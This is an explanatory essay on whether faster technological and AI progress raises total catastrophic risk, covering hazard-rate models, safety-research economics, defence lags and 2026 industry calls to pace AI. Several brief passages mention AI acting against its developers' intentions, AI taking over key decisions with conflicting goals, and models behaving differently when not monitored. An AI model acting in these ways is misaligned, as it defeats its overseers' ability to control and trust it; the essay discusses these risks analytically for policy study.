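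## Does faster progress raise the total risk, or only bring it forward?

If dangerous technologies arrive twice as fast, people face more danger each year but get through each stage of technology in half the time. The effect on total risk depends on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from the moment it arrives.

### Living at a level and moving to the next

Some risk, called state risk, builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists. For example, the United States and Russia keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, and every year brings another chance of a false alarm or a crisis that escalates. Halving the time spent in this situation halves its contribution to the cumulative risk, H.

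Step risk comes from the advance itself. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. If they had been wrong, the test would have been just as deadly in 1965 as in 1945, unless somebody had found the mistake by then.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), credits Bostrom with the distinction between state risk and step risk and applies it to AI. Gan explains that a model in use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs, which is state risk. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is step risk. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

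Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a forecasting group's judgment that there is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI is developed at full speed from fully automated programming to AI better than the top human experts. That corresponds to an H of 1.39, which Gan splits equally between state and step risk. If development took twice as long and nothing else changed, the state half would double, raising H to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe to 87.5 percent. In practice, a slower project would also leave more time for safety research.

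### One formula for both

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cover both kinds of risk with a single formula for the hazard rate:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The hazard rate |
| δ̄ | A constant that sets the overall scale |
| A | The level technology has reached |
| α | How the danger changes with the level; at α = 1, doubling A doubles the hazard rate |
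| Ȧ | The speed of progress, or how much A rises in a year |
| ζ | The speed exponent, or how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed |
| x | The share of possible consumption that people keep, from 0 to 1, after giving up the rest for safety |
| β | How well that sacrifice works; at β = 2, giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the hazard rate by 19 percent |

At ζ = 0, speed has no effect on the hazard rate, so all the risk is state risk. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, as it would if every advance carried its own fixed step risk.

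To see what speed does to the total, suppose people never change their safety policy, so that x stays at 1. The cumulative risk is then

H = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ dt

At speed Ȧ, technology needs dA/Ȧ years to advance by a small amount dA. Replacing dt with dA/Ȧ adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

H = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Over a given stretch of technology, A passes through the same values at any speed, so the total risk H depends on speed only through speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Doubling the speed multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

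In the earlier example of Bostrom's urn, with 500 inventions over 50 years, the expected number of catastrophes was 0.5 and the chance of at least one was 39 percent. The table shows what happens if people make the same 500 inventions in 25 years.

| Speed exponent ζ | Hazard rate multiplied by | H over 500 inventions | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 30% |
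| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 63% |

So if threats arrive strictly in proportion to the speed of progress, faster progress raises the risk per year but not the total risk from the same inventions. This weakens the original argument considerably, because someone who accepts all three links still has no reason to think that speed makes a catastrophe more likely in the end.

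The result holds even if later inventions are safer or more dangerous than earlier ones. The dangerous share of inventions, α, then changes, but people still meet each invention once. The result does depend on whether reaching an invention quickly makes it more dangerous.

### The same inventions or the same years

The comparison changes if we fix the number of years instead of the number of inventions. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed for 50 years raises the probability of catastrophe from 39 to 63 percent, as in the arrival model. For a person with 40 years left, the chance of a catastrophe in their lifetime rises from 33 to 55 percent. They would also get twice as many useful inventions, but they may not think that worth the extra risk. In slides presented at an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the related point that concern for the short term can be a reason to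 slow technology down.

Bringing a catastrophe forward can matter even if its total probability stays the same. If people keep inventing forever and each invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilization, civilization is certain to end eventually, however fast they invent. But it would last 100 years on average at ten inventions a year, and only 50 years at twenty.

### What would make speed itself dangerous?

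The exponent rises above 1 if inventions are more dangerous when they come close together. Suppose regulators can examine ten inventions a year, and an unexamined invention is three times as dangerous as an examined one. At twenty inventions a year, half go unexamined, so the average danger per invention doubles. Since there are also twice as many inventions, the hazard rate quadruples, which corresponds to ζ = 2. The exponent would also exceed 1 if people needed several years to learn from one dangerous experiment how to do the next one safely.

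State risk shifts the exponent in the opposite direction, because part of the hazard rate doesn't depend on speed. Nobody has measured ζ for real technologies. Measuring it would require cases in which people reached the same dangerous technology at different speeds, and for global threats there is only one history to observe.

### Why stopping is different from slowing down

At ζ = 1, halving the speed of progress doesn't change step risk in the long run, because people eventually make every invention. Stopping completely does reduce it, because people never run the risks of the inventions they give up. In 2016 the economist Charles Jones built a "Russian roulette" model in which every new idea has a small chance of killing everyone. If people value extra consumption less and less as they get richer, they eventually do best to stop inventing, because another improvement in living standards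 isn't worth the added risk. The total risk is the same however fast they reach that point.

Stopping progress is a much worse option once state risk exists. Even a low hazard rate, if constant, eventually leads to catastrophe, so freezing technology at a risky level would only postpone one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might well be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If the world repeated that century enough times, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

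If both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed may lie between the extremes. The next table uses the same 500 inventions, assuming that step risk rises with speed to the power of 1.5. At the present speed, state and step risk each contribute half of H in the middle column, while step risk contributes nine-tenths in the last column.

| Speed, compared with now | Probability if half is step risk | Probability if nine-tenths is step risk |
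|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 92% | 47% |
| Half | 49% | 34% |
| Same | 39% | 39% |
| Double | 38% | 48% |
| Four times | 43% | 60% |

The safest speed is about 1.6 times the present speed in the middle column and a little over a third of the present speed in the last. Going very slowly is dangerous in both. Whether the world should speed up or slow down depends on both the exponent and the split between the two kinds of risk, and neither has been measured well.

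The revised paper puts more emphasis on this question. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that concern for long-term survival should typically motivate faster technological development. The version that circulated in 2026, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), instead states its main result in terms of the growth rate that minimizes risk, which it describes as typically positive and possibly high. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. The new version also criticizes earlier research for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe.

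This doesn't imply that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilization more likely, although 2PM, a business newsletter, read it that way. The safest speed can be above zero and still be lower than today's, as the last column of the table shows.

### How wealth may buy safety

All these calculations assume that people don't respond to growing danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second main argument is that people would respond more as they got richer. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress) that people sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago, because they are richer and value life more. A society accepts growing risk in exchange for growing consumption while it is poor, then shifts resources into safety as it gets richer, so risk rises at first and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some kinds of pollution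 have followed it.

The strength of this effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 2, a year of consuming an amount C has a value of 1 − 1/C, where C = 1 is a life barely worth living. Doubling consumption from 2 to 4 adds 0.25 a year, while doubling it from 8 to 16 adds only 0.06. Extinction would remove 0.5 a year at a consumption of 2 and 0.875 at 8. An extra year of life is therefore worth twice as much as doubling consumption for a year in the poorer society, and 14 times as much in the richer one.

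In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where technology makes the world more dangerous unless people spend on safety, civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the hazard rate never falls quickly enough. This holds even though the model's planner makes good trade-offs, which real governments may not.

They illustrate the model with a simulation that starts in 1949, when two superpowers first had nuclear weapons. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure they took from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and the probability of surviving from now on is about 65 percent.

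If technology jumped ahead ten years, people would skip a decade in which the hazard rate rises from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. That would lower H by about 0.011 and raise the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the danger lasts for centuries and people would skip only ten years of it. Under the model's formula, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

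A permanent doubling of speed would help much more, at least halving the remaining H and raising survival from 65 percent to about 81 percent or higher. But both results treat all the risk as state risk. An extra step risk of just over 1 percent from making ten years of progress at once would cancel the benefit of the leap.

The simulation also requires enormous sacrifices. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep falls by 1.2 percent a year, so after about 60 years they would consume roughly half of what they could afford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this figure greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures taken partly for other reasons, such as disease control.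 To match the simulation, the world would still have to become far more willing to pay for safety than it has ever been.

### Does a good response make speed safer?

With step risk included, a good policy response can also change the critical value of ζ. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which gives a rational planner a reason to spend more on safety that year. Once this spending has begun, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below

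1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5, which would make faster progress safer in almost any realistic case.

They warn against relying on this result. The model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many dangers at once. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new viruses, which works about equally well however many laboratories are experimenting, but not for protective equipment, because twice as many laboratories need twice as much of it. Also, the planner in the simulation starts spending on safety only at the peak, about 25 years from now, and the threshold stays at 1 until then.

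### When protection follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard rate is A × x, and x stands for policies and tools that improve at a fixed pace however fast technology advances:

x = 1/(1 + t)²

where t is the time in years. If the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). Its total over all future time is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. An acceleration that moves k from below 1 to above it therefore turns a possible catastrophe into a certain one.

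If we scale the formula so that the hazard rate starts at 10 percent a year, then with k = 0.5 it falls to 0.01 percent after 99 years, and civilization has an 82 percent chance of surviving forever. With k = 1.5, protection improves just as quickly but can't keep up with the faster progress. The hazard rate falls only to 1 percent after 99 years, civilization has about a 17 percent chance of surviving that long, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

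This doesn't contradict the result for a fixed policy, which assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Vaccines may arrive sooner when biology advances faster, but a parliament still takes years to pass a law. AI could make the imbalance worse by speeding up some fields far more than others. The benefit of developing technologies faster in the same order is weak evidence about the effect of an acceleration that changes the order.

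Even rich governments may respond badly, because the benefits of preventing a global catastrophe go to everyone while each government pays its own costs. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on an earlier version of the model, raises another difficulty by questioning whether nuclear weapons are well described as consumption goods. People don't build bombs to enjoy them, and a richer country that fears its rivals may buy more of them.

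Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, faster growth helps largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### Is there a safe period ahead?

Getting through a dangerous period quickly is useful only if a safer one follows. People who expect a safer future often call the present a "time of perils", but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts they have shown that such a future is likely to come. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a safer future but finds it weak. The 2020 version he criticized treated consumption as the source of the danger, so people could become safer by consuming less. He argued that the most worrying risks probably come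 from the growth of technology instead.

The newer model makes technology the source of the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers him. Their answer also depends on β being greater than α. Suppose technology doubles and people keep their old standard of living, spending the entire gain on safety. The hazard rate is then multiplied by 2^(α−β). With α = 1 and β = 2, as in the simulation, it halves, but if the two values were reversed, it would double.

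Trammell and Aschenbrenner need this assumption because without it catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. That is a good reason to study the case where β is larger, but it isn't evidence that β is larger in reality. Safety spending has clearly worked against some dangers, such as air crashes and smallpox. It might work much less well against weapons that small groups can make cheaply, where a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

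If no safe period is coming, speed can't change whether a catastrophe eventually happens, and reducing today's risk is worth much less than many people suppose. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century raises that average to five, a gain of one century. If the risk is 10 percent, the average rises from nine to ten, which is the same gain. Getting through the present century protects a very long future only if the risk later falls towards zero.

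### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Faster progress might be worth having even if it raises the total risk, as long as the benefits are large enough. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year it runs. In the model, people can switch the AI off at any time and keep their gains, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption.

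A modest change in how much people value becoming richer greatly changes how long they should run the AI. At γ = 1, where every doubling of consumption is worth the same, they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. At γ = 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced an extinction risk of about 4 percent.

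Speed doesn't change the total risk people would accept, because the risk rises in proportion to growth. If the AI doubled both growth and annual risk, to 20 percent and 2 percent, people with γ = 1 would switch it off after 20 years, with the same wealth and the same 33 percent total risk. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, notes that Jones found an important exception to the case for caution. People might accept much more risk if AI also helped them live longer, because they would be risking their lives to gain longer ones.

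Jones treats the danger from AI as a single gamble, or a series of them, that ends when people stop. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in 2026, add dangers that appear later. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and give the probability of human extinction or permanent loss of control as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

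Here p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives within a given period, p₂ the probability that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare. The last term covers AI that starts with good goals but, with probability p₄, can't correct them when circumstances change. If each probability is a half, the total is about 19 percent.

Faster progress could raise p₁ for the period in question, say from 0.5 to 0.75, which would increase the total to 28 percent. If the AI would have arrived later anyway, much of that increase only brings the danger forward. Faster progress could also raise p₃ by leaving researchers less time to get an AI's goals right, which would make a catastrophe more likely whenever the AI arrived. Growiec and Prettner expect the problem to be hard partly because of short timelines and competition between developers, but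 they don't estimate how p₃ changes with speed.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk can't be brought to zero. The conclusion reverses only if the value of consumption can grow without limit, so that immense wealth could outweigh the loss of humanity's future. As in Jones's model, the result depends heavily on how much very rich people gain from becoming even richer. The probabilities are rough guesses, as Growiec and Prettner say.

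The economist Matt Clancy applied the same kind of reasoning to science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He weighed the gains in health and income from research against the harm that advances in biology might make possible, using risk estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. In that tournament, forecasters with good records put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.01 percent, while specialists put it at about 1 percent.

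With the lower forecasts, the benefits of science comfortably exceed its risks. With the specialists' forecasts, the risks can outweigh the benefits for people who give great weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. Suppose an expansion of research makes everyone alive today better off by a thousandth and raises the chance of extinction by one in ten million. The expansion does more harm than good in expectation only if extinction would destroy more than 10,000 times the value of all present lives. If the added risk is a hundred times higher, the threshold falls to 100 times that value, and many people who care about future generations would put the loss from extinction far above that.

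## Can defences, institutions and restraint keep pace?

Speed can matter even when the number of threats stays the same, because some protection takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a dangerous technology is 10 years away and the protection against it is 12 years away, leaving people unprotected for two years. If faster research halves both waits, the gap shrinks to one year. But if the protection depends on trials, treaties or training that nobody can speed up, the technology arrives in five years, the protection still takes 12, and the gap grows to seven.

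### Decisions at human speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this problem "asymmetric acceleration". In their scenario, research might go ten times as fast, fitting a century of progress into a decade, but people would still need as long as before to understand a new situation, argue about it and agree. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

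MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They don't claim that the acceleration would leave the world worse off overall, and they think AI advisers could help people decide well. But advisers can't shorten notice periods that the law requires.

Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes two gaps that appear when computers get faster and people don't. A "cybernetic gap" occurs when a process changes faster than its controllers can follow. An "ethical gap" occurs when computers act faster than people can decide what goals to give them.

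A computer worm shows why the size of a cybernetic gap matters so much. If the worm doubles the number of machines it has infected every hour and engineers need six hours to stop it, the number grows 64-fold in that time. If it doubles every half hour and the engineers still need six hours, the number grows 4,096-fold. If the engineers also become twice as fast, the growth falls back to 64-fold, which fits Sandberg's observation that nothing changes when a process and its controller speed up together.

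Some threats already leave very little time to respond. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for a telephone call, but only about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi. Automatic controls can help where people are too slow. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit-breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far. But a circuit-breaker stops only the kind of trouble that somebody specified in advance, and Sandberg warns that it may create a false sense of security.

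He also expects extra time to help most with problems that people solve mainly by learning from experience, as they did with aircraft crashes, and less with problems whose solution depends on forethought or a sudden insight.

### What a year of safety research might buy

Gan (2026) quantifies the value of extra time using a model of AI development. In the model, AI companies accumulate safety knowledge, S, by learning how to train, inspect and test their AI systems. The hazard rate is multiplied by e^(−S), so knowledge gained now reduces the risk from both current and later systems.

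In the model's main scenario, a company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, and S grows by 0.086 a month. A month of this research therefore removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year removes 64.4 percent.

More computing power is a poor substitute for time. If the company moved all its computing power to safety, safety work would have 20 times as much as before, but Gan assumes that the company would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Halving the hazard would then take about three months instead of eight.

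This creates a problem for any regulator who promises to limit both danger and delay. Without any protection, the final AI system would exceed Gan's monthly limit on danger 57-fold. Building up enough safety knowledge to meet that limit takes 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows 12 more before a rival country catches up, so the deadline is 30 months. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed in the model, building up that knowledge will take more than 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

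One workable plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then do its planned research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety work. If safety research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, this plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the main full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

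All these results depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated the rules as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. The factor of 2.8 comes from the group's judgement, so citing it as evidence that a year's delay is valuable would be circular. If safety research were half as productive, a year's delay would divide later hazard by 1.7 instead of 2.8. Gan states that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard.

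AI could also do some of the safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But if AI doubles the speed of safety research and halves the time it takes to develop stronger AI, each new system arrives with the same protection it would have had without AI's help. The hazard falls only if AI speeds up safety research more than AI development. That may be difficult, because a program's speed is easy to test, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model would behave well when it has no sign of being monitored.

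### Some harms take time to appear

Extra time also lets people discover what a technology does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, and learning by waiting. For example, giving a new drug to a million people instead of a thousand quickly reveals rare immediate side effects. But if the drug causes cancer after ten years, wider use doesn't reveal the cancers any sooner, and a thousand times as many people are at risk when they appear.

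In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society about the harm or gains more from success. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome from an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

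The reasoning is that a firm like this is never more cautious than society. If it stays below the cap, it must expect to learn something worth waiting for, and its caution also benefits everyone else. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the rule later, so the rule is more credible than a promise that would become inconvenient to keep.

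The result also holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by developing a vaccine or passing a law. But it requires a regulator who can measure the scale of a technology and enforce the cap, and the proof gives no figure for how high the cap should be. A national regulator also can't impose the cap on firms abroad.

### Does faster science favour defenders?

The case for going faster rests on new technology usually being expensive at first. Clancy points out in the 2024 version of *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that large organisations therefore get new capabilities before small groups do. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so those who do tend to work in small groups. The United States spent about 1/500 of its national output on the atomic bomb at the peak of the project, and no terrorist group has ever built one.

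Suppose the number of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year, and small groups get each capability T years after large ones. Large groups then have (1 + g)^T times as many capabilities as small ones. With a lag of 20 years, they have 1.49 times as many at 2 percent growth and 2.19 times as many at 4 percent. Faster science increases this lead even if most new capabilities are dangerous, because it increases the number of new capabilities that only the large groups, here the defenders, can use.

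AI weakens this argument if it shortens the lag. The table gives the lead in several cases.

| Access for small groups | Lead at 2% growth | Lead at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years behind | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 10 years behind | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 5 years behind | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 20 years behind, but AI gives them half of the newer capabilities at once | 1.20 | 1.37 |

If AI doubles growth from 2 to 4 percent and halves the lag from 20 years to 10, the lead barely changes. If it cuts the lag to 5 years instead, defenders are worse off than before.

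Clancy models AI in the way shown in the last row. Small groups keep their 20-year lag but immediately get a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. The lead is then

1 / [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T]

The study's printed formula has a 1 where the first x should be. This must be a mistake, because the printed version doesn't give the original lead of (1 + g)^T when x = 0. Clancy's conclusion still holds after the correction, since faster growth increases the lead as long as x is below 1. But that conclusion assumes x stays fixed. If the AI that raises growth from 2 to 4 percent also raises x from zero to more than about 0.4, the lead falls.

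The model leaves out states that develop weapons themselves, and it compares how many capabilities there are, not what they can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on better defences, because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. If there were ten such weapons and each defence had a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten defences worked would be only 60 percent.

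Forecasters in the 2022 tournament that Clancy used expected the risk to fall somewhat in the long run. By his calculations, specialists put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity at 0.18 percent a year until 2030, 0.41 percent a year from then until 2050, and 0.13 percent a year for the rest of the century. Forecasters with good records expected a much smaller rise and fall. Nobody asked either group how much of the decline would come from better defences.

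### Patches, vaccines and laws

Some of the best measurements of a race between attack and defence come from software security. The security company Mandiant estimated that in 2018 and 2019 attackers took an average of 63 days after a fix was released to exploit the flaw. In 2023 they took five days. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8 percent were still open after a year. Attackers therefore had weeks in which most of their targets were unprotected.

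Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. The WannaCry worm used that flaw 59 days later to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Even an instant fix would not have helped many of the victims, because they had not installed the one already available. AI can help programmers write fixes faster, but a hospital still has to test each update and find a safe time to restart its machines. If AI also helps double the number of published flaws, as seems to have happened in 2026, the hospital has more updates to install.

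Vaccines can be developed much faster than they once were, but the process still takes months. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine had taken about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, 11 months later.

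Most of the 11 months went on testing and manufacturing, even though companies and governments had already shortened these steps by overlapping the stages of the trials and paying for factories before the results were in. They could do this because researchers had worked on similar vaccines for years and the virus was a fairly easy target. HIV is a harder one, and still has no vaccine after more than 40 years.

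Some of the remaining delay was administrative. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the US Food and Drug Administration's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after its trial results were announced. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Scientists responded quickly to Covid-19. Clancy reports that roughly one in 20 to 25 scientific papers published in 2020 concerned the disease. In 2019 a panel of experts had rated countries on their ability to handle an epidemic, but a later study found that these ratings were almost unrelated to how many people died. There is weak evidence that countries with more capable governments vaccinated people sooner.

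Laws usually take much longer than vaccines. The table gives some well-known cases.

| Danger | Early warning | Restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors | 1999, complete British ban | 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, American public-health researchers | 1996, US ban for road vehicles | 71 years |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1987, international treaty | 13 years |
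| Gene-splicing experiments | 1974, American biologists | 1976, US research guidelines | 2 years |

These cases aren't a fair sample, because people remember the warnings that proved right. The delays also depend on which restriction is counted. Counting from the warning to the first rules would give about 33 years for asbestos, since Britain first regulated asbestos dust in 1931, and about 50 years for lead in petrol, which the United States began to reduce in the 1970s. The shorter delays at the bottom of the table are encouraging, but two cases can't show that governments in general have become faster.

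A law can also fall behind while legislators are writing it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the act came into force only in August 2024.

### Speeding up the right things

If protection can't keep pace with every new threat, people could try to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. This approach is called differential technological development.

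The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that even military secrecy kept fields apart for perhaps five years at most. Clancy, who quotes him, replies that several years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

The patent evidence supports part of von Neumann's objection. Most spillovers stay within a field or reach its close neighbours, so slowing a dangerous field might slow distant fields very little. But protection often comes from a field close to the dangerous one. The same biologists learn how a virus infects cells and how to stop it, so restricting their work could delay a vaccine as well as a weapon.

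It can also be hard to tell which technologies to slow. Open Philanthropy, a funder of scientific research, considered whether faster AI would lower the total risk of extinction by helping to prevent other dangers. It started from a 2008 survey of conference participants, whose median estimate was a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly over 85 years, the other 14 points come to 0.16 points a year. If safe AI would remove those other risks, getting it five years sooner would lower the total risk by about 0.8 points. A rise in AI risk from 5 to 5.8 percent would cancel that gain.

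Whether delaying AI would reduce the total risk depends mostly on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. If AI posed three times as much risk as all other dangers together, a rise of only 2 percent in AI risk would cancel the benefit of getting AI five years sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a year's delay to AI might reduce the total risk even if nobody could delay other dangerous technologies. But safety research probably has diminishing returns, so after some years of delay the chance of another dangerous technology arriving first would outweigh the benefit of more research.

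### Three attempts at steering

The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest success. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. A few companies made most of the world's supply and were able to develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

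Even so, some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ban lasted partly because scientists could detect violations by measuring gases in the air. They couldn't detect a banned computer program or banned work in a small biology laboratory that way.

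Biologists tried a different approach with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for experiments that might be more dangerous. They also planned to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued similar guidelines in 1976.

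The rules slowed the field only briefly. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and regulators relaxed the guidelines as experiments proved safer than many had feared. That also meant the rules were never severely tested. The meeting dealt with accidents, not weapons, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that used the same techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

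Scientists are trying to act on mirror bacteria before the threat exists. The 38 scientists who warned about them in 2024, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders not support work with that goal. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

The disagreement is mainly about earlier steps. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would make larger mirror molecules much easier to produce but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Some chemists worry that restrictions would stop useful work long before it became dangerous. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by now anyway, so the fact that none exists is not yet evidence that restraint works.

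### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In 2026, people in the AI industry began asking for restraint on AI in general. In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei wanted AI companies to host outside evaluators permanently, companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits, and governments and companies to then try to coordinate globally. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He acknowledged that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without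 government support.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree not to cross common limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but that he didn't propose an initial limit. He presumably wanted other measurements as well because perplexity, though easy to measure, might miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

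A week later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), these included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued.

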